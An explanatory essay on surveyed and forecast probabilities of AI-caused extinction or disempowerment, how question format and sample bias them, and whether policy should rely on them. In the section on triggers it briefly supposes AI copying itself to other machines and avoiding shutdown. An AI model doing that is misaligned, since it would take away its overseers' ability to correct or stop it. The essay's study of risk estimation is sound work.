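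The respondents also disagree widely, which the median does not show. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of answers to the general question ran from 0% to 70%. The mean was 16.2%, about three times the median, because a minority gave very high numbers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a much higher mean, 50.5%, for nearly the same question among people attending a public event on AI risk at Harvard. The attendees had chosen to be there, and they picked from ranges instead of writing a number.

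The survey question covered disempowerment as well as extinction, so nobody knows how much of the 5% is for literal extinction. AI Impacts included disempowerment to cover any future that amounts to the end of humanity, but it acknowledges that respondents may have given extinction only a small part of their probability. The survey therefore doesn't support headlines saying that researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity.

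### Whether the wording exaggerates the risk

Several researchers think the survey's questions encourage alarming answers. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that many of the questions take the perspective of people who expect AI to bring doom, and that some tell respondents to assume high-level machine intelligence will be built. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam did take part and regretted it, because the questions about extinction don't specify how it would happen. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face points out that the survey leaves out the main conferences on AI ethics.

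Dietterich's point about assuming high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) applies to the question about long-run outcomes. The three extinction questions do not make that assumption, and their medians were as high or higher. Van Erven is right that the general question names no mechanism, but the version that names one got the higher median, so adding detail might not lower the estimates.

Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider this a real concern, and that at least one survey should ask. AI Impacts also has evidence that worried activists aren't producing the result. In 2023, 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey, and people who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had the same 5% median as everyone else.

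That is a good answer to the objection that the sample is biased, but a weaker answer to the objection that the questions are biased, because people who have barely considered a subject are the most likely to be influenced by the wording. A respondent who had never thought about extinction might reasonably assume that nobody would ask about it if the chance were one in a million.

Dietterich also says that most respondents aren't carrying out a careful risk analysis. AI Impacts takes a similar view, calling the answers rough estimates that should often lead to more dedicated analysis rather than to action on the exact numbers.

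### Percentages and odds

The format in which people give a probability can greatly change their answer. In a survey of 912 college graduates, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 2%. In a follow-up, it showed people examples of unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X". The median was then 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower.

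The institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so it isn't clear which had the effect. Asking for a percentage encourages answers between 1 and 99, while listing examples such as lightning strikes encourages tiny ones. A reader of the institute's announcement suggested separating the two by showing some people the rare events as percentages and others everyday events as odds. An employee of the institute guessed, plausibly, that the effect would be smaller on the tournament's own participants, since most of the experts already had views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities.

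AI Impacts doubts that its respondents meant a much smaller number when they wrote 5%. Someone who believes the probability is 0.0001% and feels obliged to enter a whole number would write 0% or 1%. Confusion about small numbers would also not explain why so many people answered 10% or more. Respondents who had thought a lot about the subject, and had probably come across other rare risks while doing so, gave similar or slightly higher numbers.

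These arguments deal well with rounding, but less well with people who had no number in mind until they saw the question and may have built one from the scale in front of them. If asking for odds lowered AI researchers' answers by a factor of only ten, far less than 600,000, their 5% would become 0.5%, close to what superforecasters say. AI Impacts could test for this effect by giving a random half of its respondents the "1 in X" format.

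Part of the difficulty is that people are bad at judging very small probabilities of any kind. Morris (2023) explains in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* that people usually treat them as zero, but overweight them once asked to consider the possibility. The institute planned to test skilled forecasters in simulated worlds where the right answer is known, and to try asking whether a risk is higher or lower than a familiar one, such as being struck by lightning.

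### Experts and superforecasters after months of debate

For the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), Grace and colleagues list these medians for human extinction caused by AI by 2100:

| Group | Median | 95% confidence interval for the median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10% to 0.75% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49% to 10% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1% to 4% |
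| General existential risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9% to 14% |

The AI experts' median is eight times the superforecasters', but its confidence interval is very wide because there were so few AI experts. Their individual forecasts varied even more widely. A quarter of them gave 0.25% or less, which is below the superforecasters' median, and another quarter gave 12% or more. The XPT also used a stricter definition than the AI Impacts survey, counting extinction only if fewer than 5,000 people were left. A future in which billions of people survive but have no power would count in the AI Impacts survey but not in the XPT.

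*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side had materially changed the other's views after four months of discussion, despite bonuses for persuasive arguments.

The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023 with 22 people chosen because they disagreed. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes how 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, and 11 concerned experts spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking on video calls. They estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Debate contributed little even to this small convergence. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three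 said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, and both thought powerful AI was likely, so neither misunderstanding nor disagreement about whether it is coming explains the gap. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. But the sceptics didn't expect AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future until 2450, while the concerned group expected it in 2045. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the fate of other species, many of which died out after humans arrived. The two groups' forecasts were much closer over the next thousand years, with medians of 30%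 and 40% for a set of very bad outcomes that included extinction, the loss of half the population and a collapse in human well-being.

In the XPT, the participants who best predicted each other's forecasts were less worried, which seems to favour the lower numbers. Among the experts, the best fifth at this put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 1.1% and the worst fifth put it at 32%, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which suggests that the best predictors also understood their opponents' arguments best. Another explanation is that people tend to assume that others think as they do. Since most participants gave low numbers, this habit would have made those with low numbers look more perceptive than those with high numbers. The institute later found that accuracy on real near-term events had no clear link with views on long-term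 risk.

### Different catastrophes, different conditions

Estimates from outside these projects vary even more, partly because they describe different events. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks to have a more than 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. A financial loss of $100 billion could count as a catastrophe in that study, so its figures are not directly comparable to the XPT's 3% by 2100. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites two much higher personal estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, puts the risk of extinction at about 50%, with no time frame. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

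Williams's condition makes his number easier to use, whether or not it is right, because most estimates don't say what they assume governments will do. One reader of an essay on AI risk probabilities illustrated the problem by comparing AI to an asteroid. If astronomers found a large asteroid heading for Earth, people would probably try to deflect it, which lowers the chance of dying in an impact. It would be absurd to conclude from that lower chance that nobody needs to deflect it. Similarly, someone may cite a low estimate of AI risk to argue against regulation that the estimate already assumes. The three concerned participants who became more hopeful because politicians were paying attention had likewise factored in a political response.

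### The case against using the numbers

Advocates already cite these probabilities to support drastic policies. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, says there is broad consensus about the danger. It cites the 38% of AI Impacts respondents who gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's prediction of a 10–25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong, and computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's estimate of 20%. It could equally have cited the survey's median of 5%, or the 62% of respondents who gave less than 10%.

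Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should ignore such figures, though they don't object to forecasting catastrophe as an academic exercise. They hold that a government can legitimately restrict what people may do only if it can justify the restriction to those who lose out, and that "experts said 10%" is not a justification unless the experts can explain where the 10% came from. They see three ways to support a probability, and argue that all of them fail for extinction by AI.

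Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, but no collection of past events resembles extinction by AI. People have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as comparisons. Narayanan and Kapoor say that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

Molly Hickman, who worked at the Forecasting Research Institute and then at the forecasting site Metaculus, replies in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that nuclear escalation has hardly any precedents either, and people still have to judge how likely it is. Forecasters can also be useful on events that seem unique. In December 2021, Metaculus gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. This rose to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, two days after Al Jazeera published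 "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". The invasion began on 24 February.

This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks unique events can't be forecast, but Narayanan and Kapoor already accept that forecasting works in geopolitics. An invasion has much closer precedents than extinction by AI does. The 2023 debate also suggests that the problem is choosing between rival precedents rather than a complete lack of them. The slow pace of most historical change points to a tiny risk, while the fate of less intelligent species points to a large one, and no data can show which comparison is right.

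A well-tested theory can stand in for past cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but astronomers have counted thousands of small impacts and can use those counts to work out how often large ones occur. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. There is no such theory for AI. Some people have estimated the computing power that human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but those estimates don't measure the chance that anyone would lose control of it.

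The lack of a theory undermines low estimates as well as high ones. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is only the risk if the argument behind it is sound. The full probability of a catastrophe X, given an argument A, is

P(X) = P(X | A sound) × P(A sound) + P(X | A flawed) × P(A flawed)

Suppose a calculation puts the risk of a disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the calculation contains a serious mistake, in which case the risk would be one in 10,000. The possibility of a mistake alone contributes a risk of one in 10 million, a hundred times the calculated figure. Nobody has an argument about AI that is anywhere near 99.9% certain to be sound, so nobody can justifiably call the risk one in a million. A reader made much the same point to Narayanan and Kapoor, who say that restricting AI development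 would probably increase existential risk. If the uncertainty is as deep as they argue, it is hard to see how they can know that.

### Skill at forecasting rare events

That leaves judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They argue that even a good track record can't show that a forecaster is skilled at estimating very small risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it. The other reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower, even for a one-in-a-million event. If the two forecast different sets of events, with probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%, each would have to make about a trillion forecasts before their Brier scores reliably showed who was better.

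The trillion figure comes mostly from how they set up the comparison. The two forecasters' scores differ only on the rare events, and luck on all the others obscures that difference. If both answered the same questions, luck on the common events would cancel. If those questions were all about events with a true probability below 1%, about a thousand would be enough to pick the better forecaster 95% of the time. Forecasting platforms could manage that. Researchers can also score forecasts of slow, rare changes. *Long range subjective probability* uses forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about national borders and countries' nuclear status, which became fully resolvable in 2022.

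Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion still holds for extinction by AI, because forecasters don't have a thousand similar events to practise on. Being excellent at estimating the chance of border changes is little evidence that someone can estimate the chance of extinction by AI.

They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They mention reasons for underestimation only in a footnote, arguing that those who want to restrict freedom bear the burden of proof. That principle is defensible for lawmaking, but it doesn't help estimate the risk.

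They also worry that published medians become anchors for later estimates, so that forecasts converge without new evidence. Something like this may have happened to AI systems. Kauk put the survey's general question to 241 language models in November 2026 and got a median of 10%, with the middle 90% of models between 3.5% and 15.8%. The newer models' answers were closer together than the older models' answers. Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating what people have written, including published polls. An official who asks several chatbots for a second opinion could wrongly conclude that researchers agree.

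### Acting on a number that nobody states

Hickman's strongest reply is that policymakers who avoid numbers still have to judge how likely a catastrophe is. A minister who leaves AI alone because the risk is "negligible" has relied on a probability without stating it, so nobody can challenge it or check later whether it was reasonable. People also interpret such words differently. When researchers asked people what probability "possible" meant to them, the middle half of the answers spanned as much as 43 percentage points, according to *Improving the accuracy of geopolitical risk assessments*.

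Policymakers can misunderstand a forecast even when it is a number. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. They say a figure a thousand times smaller would be more like optimism. They think experts express vague fears as precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears.

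Both sides have a point, and they disagree less than they seem to. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that one can give a probability for a unique event, and Hickman says the exact spread of estimates matters less than finding out which events would lead to disaster and how much risk a government will accept. A probability stated with reasons is better than an unstated one. A survey median without reasons is much less useful, because it gives a government no reasons to offer the people its laws affect. It can still be used to refute the claim that no serious AI researcher is worried, which AI Impacts sees as one of its main uses.

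### One decision at 0.4%, 3% and 10%

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that suit a range of estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. An invented example shows how far this goes. A country of 50 million people values preventing one death at $5 million when it plans its roads, so losing everyone would count as a loss of $250 trillion, leaving aside people not yet born. Its government is considering two measures:

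- **Testing** of powerful AI models by outsiders would cost $5 billion and cut the risk by a hundredth, for example from 3% to 2.97%.
- **A pause** in developing stronger models would cost $500 billion and cut the risk by a tenth, from 3% to 2.7%.

If p is the risk without any action, r the share of it that a measure removes, L the loss and C the cost, then

net benefit = p × r × L − C

A measure breaks even when p = C/(r × L), which is 0.2% for testing and 2% for the pause.

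| Option | Risk of 0.4% | Risk of 3% | Risk of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Testing | +$5 billion | +$70 billion | +$245 billion |
| Pause | −$400 billion | +$250 billion | +$2,000 billion |

Testing is worth its cost at all three probabilities, so the government can go ahead without deciding whose estimate is right. It would fail Narayanan and Kapoor's stricter requirement unless it had other benefits, such as finding security flaws, because the $5 billion would be wasted if the risk were negligible. The pause is a good idea at the AI experts' figure but not at the superforecasters', so that decision does depend on whose estimate is right.

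Decision rules designed for this kind of uncertainty disagree. A government that wants the best worst-case result would choose testing, which never loses money. A government that wants to minimise regret, the gap between what it got and the best it could have had, would choose the pause, because testing falls $1,755 billion short of the pause at a risk of 10%, while the pause falls only $405 billion short of testing at 0.4%. Both rules depend entirely on the highest and lowest risk estimates, so adding one very worried or very relaxed expert could change the answer. A government would therefore have to defend its range just as it would a single number.

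The government could instead give each estimate a weight and take the average. The pause is the better option whenever that average is above 2.2%. If the government is torn between 0.4% and 10%, it should choose the pause once it gives the 10% estimate a weight of more than about 19%, even if it thinks 0.4% is more likely to be right.

The other inputs matter as much as the probability. If the pause removed only a hundredth of the risk, it would break even at a probability of 20%, above all three estimates. If it made AI more dangerous, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect of restrictions, no probability could justify it. If the government included future generations and so counted a thousand times more people, the pause would break even at 0.002%, and every estimate in the table would support it. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which an enormous stake makes even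 a tiny probability decisive.

Experts might therefore help more by estimating what policies would achieve. Morris proposes asking forecasters how likely a catastrophe is if society takes one path or another. An analyst who only needs to rank measures can ask how much each one reduces the risk. An error that inflates every estimate by the same factor doesn't change the ranking, as *Soft Triangles for Expert Aggregation* (2019) explains. In the example, testing removes ten times as much risk per dollar as the pause, whether the risk is 0.4% or 10%. Policymakers can't use this ranking to decide how much to spend in total, or whether to spend the money on pandemics instead.

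People who disagree about the numbers can also still agree about policy. One participant on the sceptical side of the 2023 debate saw no reason to respond differently to a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying than to a 25% chance, since both risks were far too high.

### Triggers

A government can also postpone an expensive decision and specify in advance what evidence would change its position. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving judgments of existential risk*, suggest using forecasting tournaments to track publicly verifiable short-run events that might lead to a catastrophe.

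Participants in the 2023 debate looked for events by 2030 that would change their estimates. One of the best candidates was a finding by METR, or a similar group, that AI could copy itself to other machines and avoid shutdown. The sceptics were unmoved by theoretical arguments but said that such demonstrations would worry them. The concerned group would be reassured if years passed without one.

The Forecasting Research Institute illustrates with numbers how much a good trigger could change a sceptic's estimate. Suppose she puts the risk at 1% and thinks an alarming event has a 20% chance of happening. She would raise her estimate to 3.37% if the event happened and lower it to 0.41% if it didn't. In the example above, a government that shared her views would start with testing and pass a law that brings in the pause if the event occurs, because 3.37% is above the 2.2% threshold. It would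 not have to adopt anyone else's estimate, and it could explain the rule to the public beforehand.

The same approach works less well for someone who is already alarmed. In the institute's matching illustration, a concerned person's estimate falls from 25% to 6.2% after good news. That is still high enough to justify the pause, so she would want it immediately. A sceptical government can therefore use triggers to decide when to act, but they don't settle the argument with people who think it should have acted already. The METR finding would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups. A trigger is also useless if the catastrophe comes without the expected warning, or if the warning comes too late to act on.

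Writing triggers down exposes mistakes in people's reasoning. Hickman imagines someone who puts the risk at one in a million and sees a 1% chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day. After such an attack, this person would raise the risk to one in 1,000. But a 1% chance of moving to one in 1,000 means that the risk must already be at least one in 100,000, ten times what the person said. Anyone can find that contradiction when the probability and the trigger are both stated, and can ask the person which number they would change.
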